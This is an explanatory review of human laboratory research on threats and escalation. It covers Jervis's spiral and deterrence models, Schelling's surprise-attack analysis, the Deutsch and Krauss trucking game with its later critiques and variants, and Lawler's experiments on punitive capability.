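# Human laboratory studies of threat capacity, escalation and the security dilemma

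## Spirals, deterrence and the games used to study them

In laboratory studies of conflict, people play games in which they can harm, threaten or reassure one another, and their pay usually depends on the outcome. Psychologists began running such games in earnest around 1960, and economists and political scientists followed. These researchers want to know why some disputes stay manageable while others end up harming everyone involved. One possible cause is threat capacity, which means having the means to harm or block another player, whether or not anyone uses or mentions them. Other possible causes are fear of a first strike, distrust, and not knowing how far the other side will go before it backs down. Most of these ideas came from the study of war, and the experiments are hard to understand without them.

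### The security dilemma

Much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening anyone, but states rarely have safety measures as harmless as that. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of this problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978).

Jervis's example is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet of that size could also raid any other country's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies, whatever the British intended. When Germany started to build a powerful navy, the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British victory at sea would bring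 Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks the British were partly right, because the German navy was an instrument against Britain. But they tended to forget that Britain could seize German colonies and stop German trade in any quarrel, which the Germans knew well. Germany had hoped its ships would discourage Britain from acting against German interests. Instead, as the political science site Good Authority recounts, Britain built more ships and moved closer to France.

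The term "security dilemma" predates Jervis's work. John Herz introduced it in 1950, and the historian Herbert Butterfield wrote about much the same predicament around that time. Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler, in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* (2022), recall an American scholar admitting that he had always thought Jervis invented the term.

Jervis's own contribution was largely psychological. He argued that the dilemma is more severe when leaders fail to see it. A government that knows its weapons are defensive, and assumes that everyone else knows this too, can only explain a foreign protest as a sign that the protester has aggressive plans. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the American Secretary of State, told a Senate committee that any nation that felt the NATO treaty was aimed at it should remember the Biblical line about the guilty fleeing when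 nobody pursues them.

### Two explanations of escalation

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis described two models of how disputes get worse. In the spiral model, conflict grows because each side reads the other's defensive acts and threats as hostile and responds in kind. In the deterrence model, weakness causes conflict by tempting an aggressor, and the power to punish prevents it.

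MIT OpenCourseWare's course handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017) describes each model as a series of steps. In the spiral model, one state punishes another, believing this will improve its behavior. The other state, angry or frightened, widens its aims or becomes readier to fight for them. The punisher concludes that it was too mild and punishes harder, and two states with only minor differences can go to war this way. In the deterrence model, one state begins by making a concession. The other believes its threats won the concession, so it threatens again and asks for more. When the conceding state finally sets a limit, its opponent doesn't believe the warning, crosses the limit and sets off the war. The spiral model requires only the punisher's mistake, but the deterrence model requires two mistakes, because the conceding state misjudges the effect of its concession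 and its opponent then misjudges the warning.

The spiral model implies that a state should conciliate its opponent, while the deterrence model implies that it should stand firm. Either policy can be disastrous against the wrong opponent. Jervis observes that the British, partly because of what they believed about the origins of the First World War, treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, a policy that would have suited a Germany content with its borders. The handout therefore makes the choice depend on whether the other state is an aggressor and whether it knows that it is one, since an aggressor that sincerely thinks itself the injured party may take firmness as provocation.

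Booth and Wheeler, in the H-Diplo/ISSF tribute, report a long-standing complaint that the spiral and deterrence models sort states too neatly into the frightened and the greedy. Some states believe they can be safe only by expanding at their neighbors' expense. Jervis accepted that an adversary could be frightened and greedy at once, or frightened on one issue and greedy on another. The complaint seems fair as a point about history, but it matters less for an experimenter, who can give the players a particular motive and observe how they behave.

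The models can be tested against each other when they predict different effects from the same change. Suppose two evenly matched parties to a dispute both acquire the power to hurt each other, or the power they already have becomes more destructive. The deterrence model predicts fewer attacks because each side now has more to lose from retaliation, while the spiral model predicts more because each has more to fear from the other and more reason to suspect its motives. The sociologists Lawler, Ford and Blegen (1988) designed a study around this disagreement in *Coercive Capability in Conflict*. They compared a theory of "bilateral deterrence" with a theory of conflict spirals that contradicts it both when the two sides have equal power and when they don't.

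The effect of adding weapons may depend on how heavily armed the two sides already are. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, use a mathematical model to show that weapons always deter when both sides have complete information. When the two sides assess their situation differently, adding weapons can make peace easier to sustain over one range of armament and harder over another. An experiment that compares only two levels of weaponry could therefore support either the spiral model or the deterrence model, depending on which levels it uses.

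### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The spiral in the handout depends on people misreading each other. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) asked whether fear could reinforce itself even between people who make no mistakes about each other. He imagines going downstairs at night with a gun to investigate a noise and meeting a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on. Each one's reason to fire first gives the other a reason to do the same. An attack made because the attacker expects to be attacked, and not for gain, is called a preemptive strike.

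Schelling assigns peace a value of 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a war that both start together 0, and falling victim to a surprise attack −0.5, so neither side does better by attacking than by living in peace. He then adds a known probability, *P*, that a player will attack when he shouldn't, through irrationality or accident or because the payoffs are not what they seem. One would expect these small probabilities to compound as each side reacts to the other's worry.

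Between calculating players who know the odds, fear either causes war or has no effect; it does not gradually make war more likely. Let *h* be the value of a successful surprise, −*h* the loss to its victim, and *P* the chance that the other side attacks by mistake. A player who holds back can expect (1 − *P*) − *hP*, and one who attacks can expect (1 − *P*)*h*. Holding back is better exactly when *P* is less than 1 − *h*, which here is one half. (The player's own chance of attacking by mistake lowers what he can expect from holding back but does not change this limit.) If both sides' probabilities are under the limit, both can see that neither has reason to strike, so worrying about the other's worries gives neither a reason to attack. If even one side's probability is over the limit, the other must strike in self-defense, the first side knows this, and both attack.

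Schelling had to change the players to get the gradual spiral back. If the householder shoots from nervousness instead of calculation, and grows more nervous as the burglar does, the two work each other up. Governments that do calculate can fall into the same spiral through their warning systems. A warning system may mistake a flock of birds for bombers and provoke an attack, or mistake bombers for birds and let an attack through. For a given budget, guarding against one error generally means accepting more of the other. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will accept more false alarms. This makes it more dangerous to its rival, which then accepts more false alarms too.

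A player can gain by losing the ability to surprise his opponent, because the opponent then has less reason to preempt. Schelling compares this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. He says that if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

Whether real people behave more like the calculating burglar or the nervous one is an empirical question. Schelling acknowledged this at the start of the book, where he warned that a theory built on rational behavior might be a good approximation or a caricature.

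### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Laboratory studies test much of this argument with two small games. In each, two players choose simultaneously whether to hold back or attack. The numbers below rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with player A's rank first.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A attacks | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

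**Stag hunt**

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A attacks | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The prisoner's dilemma is named after two suspects who are interrogated separately, each with an incentive to accuse the other. The stag hunt comes from Rousseau. Hunters who cooperate will trap a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Many writers call it the assurance game because each hunter lacks assurance that the others will cooperate. Schelling's payoffs for surprise attack (1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5) have the same order as those in the stag hunt.

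The games differ only in how players rank their top two outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma a player most prefers to attack someone who holds back, while in the stag hunt a player most prefers that both hold back. This affects what an observer can infer from an attack. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, attacking gives a player the better result whatever the other does, so an observer can't tell whether the motive was greed, fear or both. In the stag hunt, a player who is sure the other will hold back does worse by attacking, so an attack suggests fear. Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist at MIT, makes the same distinction in his lecture notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, between opportunistic wars, in which a state strikes first for gain, and preemptive wars, in which it strikes to keep the other side from striking first. How confident a player has to be before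 holding back makes sense depends on the exact payoffs, which are covered in the later discussion of failures of trust.

Inferring fear from an attack assumes that players want what the experimenter pays them for. Someone who cares more about beating the other player than about earning money may prefer the stag hunt's 3-to-1 result to its 4-to-4, and would then attack without fear. Repetition also makes the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma harder to distinguish. Jervis notes that an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma can be analyzed much like a stag hunt, because exploiting the other player now puts future cooperation at risk.

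Chicken, a closely related game, fits the deterrence model better. In Chicken, mutual attack is the worst outcome for both players, so a player who expects an attack does best to give way. In the stag hunt, a player who expects an attack has reason to attack too. Because they have different games in mind, the two sides in the spiral-deterrence argument can reasonably expect opposite results from the same show of strength.

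Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the international problem they are supposed to illustrate, and that a security dilemma need not have the consequences people attribute to it. This is hard to dispute as an objection to drawing conclusions about world politics directly from a two-by-two table. Experimenters can still make the smaller claim that the games separate motives that real disputes mix together. By changing the payoffs, they can also vary four of the five conditions that, on Jervis's account, make cooperation more likely. These four are greater gains from mutual restraint, less harm to the victim of exploitation, less temptation to exploit, and greater losses from mutual conflict. The fifth is greater confidence in the other side. Jervis already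 cited laboratory prisoner's dilemmas in support of this list.

### Threats, types and signals

Many experiments add communication, or hide something about the players from each other, and this takes a little more vocabulary.

A threat is an announcement that harm will follow if someone takes a particular action, and a punishment is the harm itself. The distinction matters because a fully successful threat never leads to a punishment. Schelling stressed that a threat deters only if it comes with an implied promise not to harm someone who complies, since a player who expects to suffer either way has no reason to obey.

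A player's type is a private characteristic, drawn at random with probabilities that all the players know. The type that matters most in a crisis is resolve, which is how large a loss a player will accept rather than back down. Usually only the player knows how resolved they are, and players with weak resolve have an interest in hiding it.

Cheap talk consists of messages that anyone can send without loss and that bind nobody. A costly signal is an act that reveals a player's type because other types would lose too much by taking it. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) shows that cheap talk can also carry information, even though anyone can say he is determined to fight. In its model, a state that feels threatened can yield, stand firm, look for new allies, build arms or strike first. Once a state has options beyond yielding or standing firm, even diplomatic statements of this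 kind can change what an adversary believes about the speaker's intentions. *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (Fearon, 1994) tested a crisis-bargaining model against historical evidence, the kind of data on which most of this theory was first tested.

### What an experiment can and cannot settle

The two models are hard to tell apart from historical evidence. The naval race looks like a spiral, but hostility would also grow step by step if two states with incompatible aims were slowly learning what the other wanted. The United States and Japan grew more hostile throughout the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Each may have misread the other, or Japan may have been determined to dominate China and the United States determined to stop it, in which case the escalation only revealed an existing conflict. Comparing many cases is of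 limited help because states that arm heavily tend to have dangerous neighbors. If they also fight more wars, the danger may explain both the arming and the wars.

An experimenter can give a hundred pairs of strangers the same dispute and randomly choose which pairs also receive the means to harm each other. Each version of the experiment is called a treatment and differs from the others in the feature under test. Because the assignment is random, the armed pairs have no systematic tendency to be more suspicious or quarrelsome than the unarmed pairs. If the armed pairs end up worse off by more than chance would explain, the power to harm is responsible. The trucking game of 1960 compared bargainers with and without such a power. The experimenter also sets the payoffs, and so knows whether an attack could have benefited the attacker, which no historian of 1914 can know. Real payments give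 players some reason to act carefully, since a rash attack reduces their earnings, whereas people who only tell a researcher how they would behave in a crisis have no money at stake.

The stakes in these experiments are typically small, and the players are often students. They don't answer to voters or consult generals, and they may never meet again after the hour-long session. Most also decide alone, which matters because, as Schelling pointed out, a government deciding by vote can drift toward attack as one member after another becomes fearful enough to support it, even if a single calculating player would not. The largest limitation is that the experimenter sets the payoffs. A laboratory stag hunt can therefore show how people behave in a stag hunt, but it takes other evidence to show that Europe in 1914 was in one.

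## The trucking game: does having a threat cause conflict?

In 1960 Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss, psychologists at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published an experiment in which pairs of people ran imaginary trucking companies that needed the same stretch of road. Some players had a gate that could close the shared stretch. Deutsch and Krauss wanted to know whether two people in a dispute do better or worse when one or both can threaten the other. Much of the later laboratory work on threat capacity extends or challenges this experiment.

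Mack (1969), in *Personality, Payoff Information, and Behaviour in a Two-Person Bargaining Game*, quotes Deutsch and Krauss's definition of a bargaining situation. Both parties must see that some agreement would leave each of them better off, or at least no worse off, than no agreement. They must also see that more than one such agreement is possible, and that they disagree about which is best. Two companies sharing a road fit this definition well. Either company could always go first, or they could take turns. Any of these arrangements is better than a traffic jam, but each company would rather go first.

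### The road, the gates and the pay

Women played the game in pairs, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Resource Dilemma Games* (2016). PsyBlog's *Negotiation In Psychology* (2023) adds that participants in these studies were clerical workers at the Laboratories. One player in each pair ran a company called Acme and the other ran one called Bolt. Each started with $4 of imaginary money and had to drive a truck from her own starting point to her own destination on the far side of the map.

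The two direct routes ran in opposite directions along a shared one-lane stretch of road. If the trucks met there, one had to back up before the other could get through. Each company also had a long, winding alternative route that only it used.

A completed trip paid 60 cents minus 1 cent for every second it took, so a trip longer than 60 seconds lost money. Deutsch and Krauss told the players to expect to lose at least 10 cents whenever they took the long road, which means that route took at least 70 seconds.

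Deutsch and Krauss then ran the game in three versions. The "no threat" version had no gates. In the "unilateral threat" version, Acme had a gate at its end of the one-lane stretch, and in the "bilateral threat" version, Bolt also had one at the other end. Acme could close its gate to stop Bolt's truck, force it to back up, then reopen the gate and drive through. They varied threat capacity, since nobody had to close a gate or even mention it.

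Mack illustrates the pay rule with a trip of 20 seconds, which earns 40 cents. To show what was at stake on each trip, we can assume that a clear run along the short road also takes 20 seconds and that backing out takes as long as driving in. For the long road, we can use 70 seconds, the minimum implied by the players' instructions.

| What happens on the trip | Acme | Bolt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
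| Bolt waits until Acme has arrived, then goes | +40¢ | +20¢ | +60¢ |
| Acme uses the short road, Bolt takes the long one | +40¢ | −10¢ | +30¢ |
| Both take the long road | −10¢ | −10¢ | −20¢ |
| The trucks meet halfway and sit for 40 seconds, then Bolt backs out | 0¢ | −20¢ | −20¢ |

Companies that take turns going first average 30 cents a trip each. A standoff costs the pair 2 cents a second, so 30 seconds wipes out everything they could have earned, and 40 seconds leaves them as badly off as if both had taken the long road. Waiting for the other truck to pass costs little by comparison. As in Chicken, a player who is certain the other won't yield does better by yielding, even though it means coming second.

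A company with a gate is tempted to close it. If Acme closes its gate on every trip and Bolt always takes the long road without arguing, Acme makes 40 cents a trip instead of 30, and Bolt loses 10 cents instead of making 30. But if both companies have gates and keep them closed, neither can use the short road and both lose money.

### What Deutsch and Krauss expected and what they found

Deutsch and Krauss defined a threat as expressing an intention to harm someone else's interests. Ramsey (1974), in *Social Psychological Threat Research*, sets out the two hypotheses behind their study. The first is that people whose interests conflict will use a threat, if they have one, to make the other side yield, and will be more inclined to use it the sharper the conflict is. The second is that people who are threatened will take the threat as a sign of hostility and will threaten back, resist harder,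 or do both. If both hypotheses are right, giving people gates is enough to cause conflict between them even when neither side wants it.

The results followed the order these hypotheses predict. Pairs without gates soon learned to share the road, and this was the only version in which players made an overall profit. Pairs with one gate did worse, and pairs with two gates lost the most. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong reports that conflict broke out immediately in the two-gate version and that the trucks spent much of their time stuck in the middle of the road.

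In the one-gate pairs, Acme lost less than Bolt, so the gate did give it an advantage over Bolt. But Acme still did worse than players in pairs with no gates. The arithmetic above suggests that if every Bolt had taken the long road as soon as the gate closed, Acme would have come out ahead of companies that took turns. Acme's losses must therefore have come from time the pair spent contesting the road, or from time Acme wasted handling its own gate. Time spent contesting the road is what one would expect if players resist a threat instead of yielding to it.

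The two companies each did worse when both had gates than when only Acme did. This is harder to reconcile with the deterrence model, under which Bolt's gate should have made Acme more reluctant to close its own. Deutsch and Krauss concluded that a person who faces an armed opponent is better off without the means to retaliate in kind.

This is good evidence for one part of the spiral model, the claim that arming both sides can make both worse off, but weaker evidence that the players misread each other. Unlike in the stag hunt, players in the trucking game can try to gain at each other's expense, so a player who sees a closed gate as an attempt to take more than a fair share may be right. Players may have closed their gates to get ahead, to stop the other from getting ahead, or because they were annoyed, and their earnings look much the same in each case.

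Players without gates still had some capacity to threaten each other, because anyone could park a truck in the middle of the road. But the player who did this would also be stuck, and would lose a cent for every cent the other player lost. Strictly speaking, the experiment compares people who can block each other only by getting stuck themselves with people who also have gates for that purpose.

### Letting the players talk

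The players in the original experiment couldn't talk to each other. Two people who can talk would presumably agree quickly on how to share a one-lane road, so Deutsch and Krauss then tested whether the lack of communication had caused the conflict.

*The Face of Bargaining* (1961) compares players who could not speak, players who could, and players who had to. Allowing players to talk made no difference to how well the pairs did. Requiring them to talk helped only when one player had a gate. When neither player had a gate, they had little to gain from talking because they could already reach the best available earnings. When both had gates, talking did not help even though they had much to gain.

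Accounts of Deutsch and Krauss's *Studies of interpersonal bargaining* (1962), which expanded the series to nine conditions by PsyBlog's count, describe the same pattern. Michelini's *The Norm of Equity as a Factor* (1973) reports that two-gate pairs again used their gates against each other and earned much less, and that the results did not differ significantly when both players could speak. Ramsey goes further, saying that the threat potential was powerful enough to cancel out any good the extra communication could have done.

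*The Face of Bargaining* interprets these findings partly in terms of "face". A player who backs up because someone has shut a gate on her loses about 20 cents, the same as if she had let the other truck through as a courtesy, but she also looks weak, and she may be willing to lose more money to avoid that. Talking doesn't remove this loss of face, and can add to it if the talk consists of demands. Ramsey cites a 1968 study by Brown that fits this idea, in which people who had lost face in front of an audience that mattered to them were more likely to retaliate against a threat.

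In 1966, Krauss and Deutsch tried a third approach, in which they "tutored" some players by instructing them beforehand to make proposals fair to both sides. These players bargained more successfully. Talking also worked better after a pair had deadlocked than before, perhaps because both players had by then seen how much they lost in a deadlock.

So the content and timing of what people say matter more than whether they have a telephone. But telling people to propose fair deals is fairly close to telling them to settle, so some of the improvement from tutoring may be politeness towards the experimenter. The result shows that threat capacity doesn't make agreement impossible, but not that people would find the fair proposal on their own. A later scenario version, the *Bamberg Trucking Game*, offers another way to study content. Drivers may call each other at any time, and each participant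 writes instructions for her driver before the truck sets off, so researchers can see what people intend before anyone has blocked anyone.

### Was it the threat or the blockade?

Closing the gate signaled to Bolt that Acme meant to go first, and it also cost Bolt a cent a second from the moment the truck stopped. A player could not use the gate as a warning without also inflicting the harm. The gate was therefore both a threat and a punishment, and the experiment can't show which of them caused the conflict.

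This is probably the most damaging criticism of the study as a study of threats. Mack lists Kelley (1965), in *Experimental studies of threats in interpersonal negotiations*, among several researchers who challenged the conclusions about threats drawn from the trucking game. Michelini cites experiments by Shomer, Davis and Kelley (1966) and by Fischer (1969) indicating that punishment may provoke destructive and retaliatory moves more than threats do. Schelling's point that a threat needs an implied promise gives a reason to expect this, since closing the gate before the other player has had a chance to comply offers her no such promise.

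A 1967 study by Gumpert, described by Ramsey, points the same way. It combined the ability to threaten with different amounts of power to punish. Bargainers with both the ability to threaten and the power to punish made more threats, and their opponents were more likely to believe them. These bargainers also became more competitive and reached worse outcomes. If threats were all that mattered, being believed should have helped them. How the size of the punishment changes behavior is a separate question that needs its own experiments.

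*Credible Threats* (2025), an economics experiment in which players could send each other threats, found that the messages themselves changed what players believed and expected to earn, and made costly punishment more likely. The messages also deterred other players from taking advantage of the situation, which is part of what the deterrence model predicts. Deutsch and Krauss could not have seen this deterrent effect, because their players could not use the gate to make a threat without causing harm.

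Mack reports that Borah (1963) repeated the original experiment and concluded that its results were probably a spurious effect of the length of the alternative route and of differences between the three versions that made them hard to compare.

If the long road took 50 seconds instead of 70, a player shut out of the short road would make 10 cents on the trip instead of losing 10. Two companies with closed gates would then both earn a small profit. Whether pairs with gates made or lost money thus depended partly on a road length that Deutsch and Krauss chose, so the fact that they lost money does not mean much. The ranking of the three versions depends less on that choice. Even with a 50-second detour, two closed gates would bring the pair 20 cents, against 60 for taking turns, so closing the gates would still leave them worse off.

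In a second experiment, Borah replaced the road with electric shocks that players could give each other. Borah told some players that a shock was a means of forcing the other to yield, told others that it was a way of threatening unpleasantness to come, and gave some no explanation. None of this significantly changed how well the players did.

The shocks had no statistically significant effect on the negotiation, although they should have ruined it if having the means to hurt someone were enough to do so. This is possibly because a shock hurts but doesn't hold up a truck, whereas a closed gate uses up the money that the players are bargaining over. That would suggest that the harm in the trucking game came more from blocking than from hostility. But a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that there is no effect, and the shocks differed from the gates in too many ways for a clean comparison.

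### Playing for imaginary money

The money in the 1960 experiment was imaginary, so a player who kept her gate shut out of spite lost nothing real. If she got real satisfaction from not giving in, she gained more from being stubborn than she lost.

Philip Gallo tested this in 1966 with a version of the trucking game. *The effects of reward structure and partner's cooperation upon strategy* reports that, in his study, pairs who played for money cooperated more than pairs who played for imaginary points. This is evidence against using the losses in the original experiment to predict how people would act when a conflict costs them money.

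Comparing real with imaginary money among players of the same game doesn't show whether gates do harm when the money is real. Paid players might cooperate more in every version of the game and still cooperate less with gates than without them. Testing this would require comparing paid pairs who have gates with paid pairs who don't.

*The effects of reward structure and partner's cooperation upon strategy* describes another experiment, in which people played a modified prisoner's dilemma with a partner who was either cooperative or competitive. In one group, people playing for points cooperated significantly more when their partner stood to win money. In a second group, people answered their partner's strategy in kind only when they were playing for money. Real stakes may therefore make people more responsive to each other as well as more careful. This responsiveness should help a pair that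 begins by sharing the road, but it could make things worse for a pair that begins by shutting gates, because answering in kind also drives spirals of conflict.

Mack raises a more general difficulty, which is that money, real or imaginary, may not measure how much a player values an outcome. The same sum may matter a lot to a poor player and little to a rich one. A father playing dominoes with his young son may let the boy win and be satisfied with the result. Similarly, a competitive player in the trucking game might have counted Acme's result in the one-gate version as a success because Bolt did worse.

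### Practice, and changes to the game

In many cases the players learned to deal with the gates and improved their earnings as the session went on. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong cites the 1966 study by Shomer, Davis and Kelley for this, along with later work by Lawler, Ford and Blegen. An average over a whole session combines the early trips, when players were finding out what the gates did, with the later ones, when some had learned to deal with them.

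How much this matters depends on what the experiment is for. The later trips are encouraging, and they are more informative about whether two companies that share a road for years will fight over it forever. The early trips are a better guide to a crisis between parties who have never had one before, because those parties have had no practice. Mack mentions evidence that people don't really learn to play even a two-by-two game until they have played it about a hundred times, and by that standard most laboratory subjects are beginners.

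The repeated trips are also not independent. Mack argues that winning 5 points means more to a player who has 10 than to one who has 210, and that a bored player may change strategy just for variety. Grudges may also carry over between trips, and by the tenth trip they may have little to do with who has a gate.

Gallo simplified the game so that players no longer had to watch two trucks move along a map. He argued that a player in the gateless version has, in effect, three choices: take the short road now, wait, or take the long road. He put these into a three-by-three table, moved the companies to Southern California, and ran a pilot study to check that the new procedure gave similar results. Mack reports that the results corresponded to those of Deutsch and Krauss, which suggests that the pattern did not come from the mechanics of driving. Other researchers moved the bargaining onto computers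 and found that pairs earned less when both players used the threat than when at least one did not.

Mack's version replaced the trucks with rail freight. Two manufacturers each have goods to send south, but the fast rail service has only one container free. A manufacturer that gets it on the first attempt earns 20 points, one that waits its turn earns 15, and one that takes the slow train earns 10. If both try for the container, or both wait, they are delayed and every payoff drops by 5. After six failed attempts, both lose 25 points. The game has no gates because Mack was interested in personality and information rather than threats.

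Mack had 48 pairs of men and 48 pairs of women play 30 rounds each. Half of the pairs knew what the other company stood to earn, and half had only incomplete information. Neither the information nor the players' sex made a difference. The finding about sex is useful because the original study used only women, but it is limited because Mack's players had no gates. Men and women might share a road equally well but react differently when somebody closes it.

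Personality seemed to matter a little. Mack tested the players on 53 traits and found that a handful, including emotional stability and cooperativeness, were related to how they played. But with four measures of play, this meant more than two hundred possible relationships, and about ten would meet the usual one-in-twenty standard by luck alone. These results are therefore best treated as hypotheses for other studies to test.

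### How much of the claim is left

By the end of the 1960s, critics had objected to the gates, the money and the length of the road. Froman and Cohen responded in 1969 with a new test meant to avoid these problems as far as possible. They replaced the trucking game with a bargaining game similar to one that Siegel and Fouraker had used in 1960. Mack reports that their data still strongly supported the claim that having a threat available makes bargaining less efficient.

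That result is more useful than another repetition of the trucking game would have been, because the road can't explain it. Together with the original ranking and Gallo's pilot study, it is reasonable evidence that giving bargainers a means of coercion often costs them money. The evidence is weaker for Deutsch and Krauss's explanation that threats provoke hostility and resistance. Experiments with the gate never separated the effect of a threat from that of the harm threatened, and Borah's shocks suggest that some kinds of harm may barely change a negotiation. The advice to go unarmed against an armed opponent is even less well supported as a general rule, because it rests on a game in which the most an armed opponent can do is force the other player onto a longer route.

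Deutsch became more cautious and, according to Ramsey, wrote in 1973 that threats need not have harmful effects. Players in the early experiments were likely to see a threat as an illegitimate claim, but people may accept one as legitimate if it comes from someone with higher status or greater need. Kelley had also stressed legitimacy and the needs behind a threat. Deutsch added other factors that could change the outcome, including how credible the threat is, how clearly it states its conditions, and its style.

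Michelini tested the idea of legitimacy directly in three experiments. In the first, people played a series of prisoner's dilemmas with partners who, unknown to them, did not exist. A threat from a new partner made them more cooperative only if they knew that this partner had lost out in earlier rounds. They continued to cooperate more even after the partner could no longer punish them. A threat that seemed meant to correct an unfairness apparently gave people a reason to cooperate besides fear.

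In the second experiment, people did a task and then had $6 to divide with a fellow worker, who was secretly working for the experimenter. The worker sent a threat, a suggestion or no message. People thought slightly less of a worker who threatened them than of one who didn't, but the difference was rarely significant. Whether the worker asked for a fair share mattered more than whether the request came as a threat.

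The third experiment comes closest to isolating threat capacity. There was less money to divide, so giving a generous share was a real sacrifice, and only some of the fellow workers had the power to punish. Those who had it received a fairer share than those who didn't, whatever kind of message they sent. Merely having the power made the division fairer, which is nearly the opposite of what happened with Acme's gate.

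The two results are compatible if people's response to power depends on how they expect its owner to use it. Michelini suggested that as interests become harder to reconcile, people worry more that the other side will use its power arbitrarily to deny them any share. Acme could use its gate to deny Bolt a share because every trip on the only other road lost money, and doing so would be arbitrary because Acme had no better claim to go first.

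## Stronger punishments: deterrence or spiral?

Bargainers in the trucking game either had a gate across a road or had none, so experimenters could study the effect of having a means of coercion, but not what happens as the harm each side can do grows from slight to ruinous. Researchers call the size of that possible harm a player's punitive capability. The deterrence and spiral models make different predictions about what happens when it grows on both sides.

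### Total power and relative power

Lawler pointed out in *Power Processes in Bargaining* (1992) that many experiments on coercion change total power and relative power at the same time. Total power is the two sides' capabilities added together, and relative power is how evenly they share it. If each side's capability can range from 1 to 10, two players with 9 units each are as evenly matched as two players with 2 units each, but they can do each other far more harm. If a pair goes from 2 and 8 to 4 and 6, relative power changes while total power stays at 10.

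In the trucking game, giving Acme a gate raised the pair's total power and made the two players unequal. Giving Bolt a gate as well raised the total again but restored equality. Comparing the three versions therefore can't show how much of the damage came from inequality and how much from total power.

Lawler set out two theories that distinguish total power from relative power. Bilateral deterrence theory predicts that when two equally matched players both become more dangerous, they punish each other less often, because each has more reason to fear retaliation and less reason to expect an attack. Conflict spiral theory predicts that they punish each other more often, because each is more tempted to use its power and expects the other to be tempted too.

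The theories also differ on unequal power. Under bilateral deterrence theory, inequality makes both sides more aggressive, the stronger because it has little to fear from retaliation and the weaker because it expects to be attacked. The prediction about the weaker side was unusual, because bargaining researchers had usually assumed that a stronger party exploits its advantage and a weaker one submits.

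| | Bilateral deterrence theory | Conflict spiral theory |
|---|---|---|
| Equal power, larger capabilities on both sides | Fewer punishments | More punishments |
| Unequal power compared with equal power | More punishments | Fewer punishments |

Lawler and colleagues tested these predictions in two bargaining experiments. In this line of research, two people exchange offers over several rounds on an issue where one side's gain is the other's loss. Neither knows what a given settlement is worth to the other. Each represents an imaginary group and has instructions to get as much as possible for it, without regard to the other group. In any round, a player can also damage the other side's resources. The experimenter sets how much a player can destroy, for example 10 or 90 percent, and counts how often the two players inflict damage in total.

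Both experiments supported bilateral deterrence theory. Equally matched players punished each other less often when they could do more damage. Unequal pairs punished more than equal pairs, and the weaker player punished about as often as the stronger one. Lawler and Samuel Bacharach had found the same pattern in an experiment published in 1987. Players also conceded more when total power was high and when the two sides shared it equally, though this pattern was weaker.

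Total damage depends on the size of punishments as well as their number. If one punishment in a 90 percent pair destroys nine times as much as one in a 10 percent pair, the 90 percent pair suffers less damage overall only if it punishes less than a ninth as often, so both sides can end up poorer even with fewer attacks.

In one of the studies, larger capabilities reduced punishment mainly in the later rounds, after the players had felt its effects. The players therefore seem to have learned deterrence partly from punishments it had failed to prevent. That is tolerable when the result is that an imaginary group loses some resources. Lawler advised caution about applying the theory to an arms race, because it assumes that punishments are mild enough to happen repeatedly and that deterrence is imperfect enough for some punishments to occur and be counted.

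### Strong and weak bargainers

Harvey Hornstein had tested deterrence in 1965, with less encouraging results. In his game, as Michelini describes it, players acted as realtors buying land from each other. A player could send an ordinary offer or one with a threat, and could carry out the threat with a "stock sale" slip that cut the other's profit by a fixed percentage. In the unequal pairs, the weaker player could cut the other's profit by 10 percent and the stronger player by 20, 50 or 90 percent.

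Hornstein expected the stronger player to threaten and punish more, the weaker player to give in more, and both differences to grow with the gap in power. The stronger player sent more threats than the weaker one when the gap was wide, but fewer when it was narrow. Punishments followed the opposite pattern, with the stronger player punishing less across a wide gap and more across a narrow one. Both strong and weak players yielded to threats more often as the gap widened. The only expectation that held up fairly well was that weaker players would accept more offers as the gap grew.

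The weaker player stayed at 10 percent throughout, so widening the gap also raised the two players' combined power, from 30 percent to 60 and then 100. Lawler cites Hornstein's study as an example of an experiment that mixes the effects of the power gap and total power. Hornstein's simpler explanation was that his players never saw the difference in power as a difference in status. Michelini adds that playing only for points may have contributed to this.

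Michener and Cohen (1973) made differences in punishment easy to notice. They paid their players, who represented nations negotiating over six undersea facilities, and each punishment killed part of the other nation's population. The stronger nation could destroy 30 to 90 percent and the weaker one 10 to 70 percent, in steps of 10 and always at least 20 points apart, which allows 28 pairings. Here the weaker player punished less as the stronger player became more destructive, and yielded to threats more as its own capability shrank. The stronger player also earned more. But how often players made threats did not depend on the size of the punishments or the gap between them.

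This is good evidence that a strong player can deter a weak one. It is harder to reconcile with the later experiments, in which weaker players expected an attack and punished about as often as their stronger opponents. Lawler restricts his prediction to weaker parties that have a "significant" amount of power, but he doesn't specify how much that is. Until someone does, his theory is compatible both with a weak player who resists and with one who submits, so that part of it is hard to refute.

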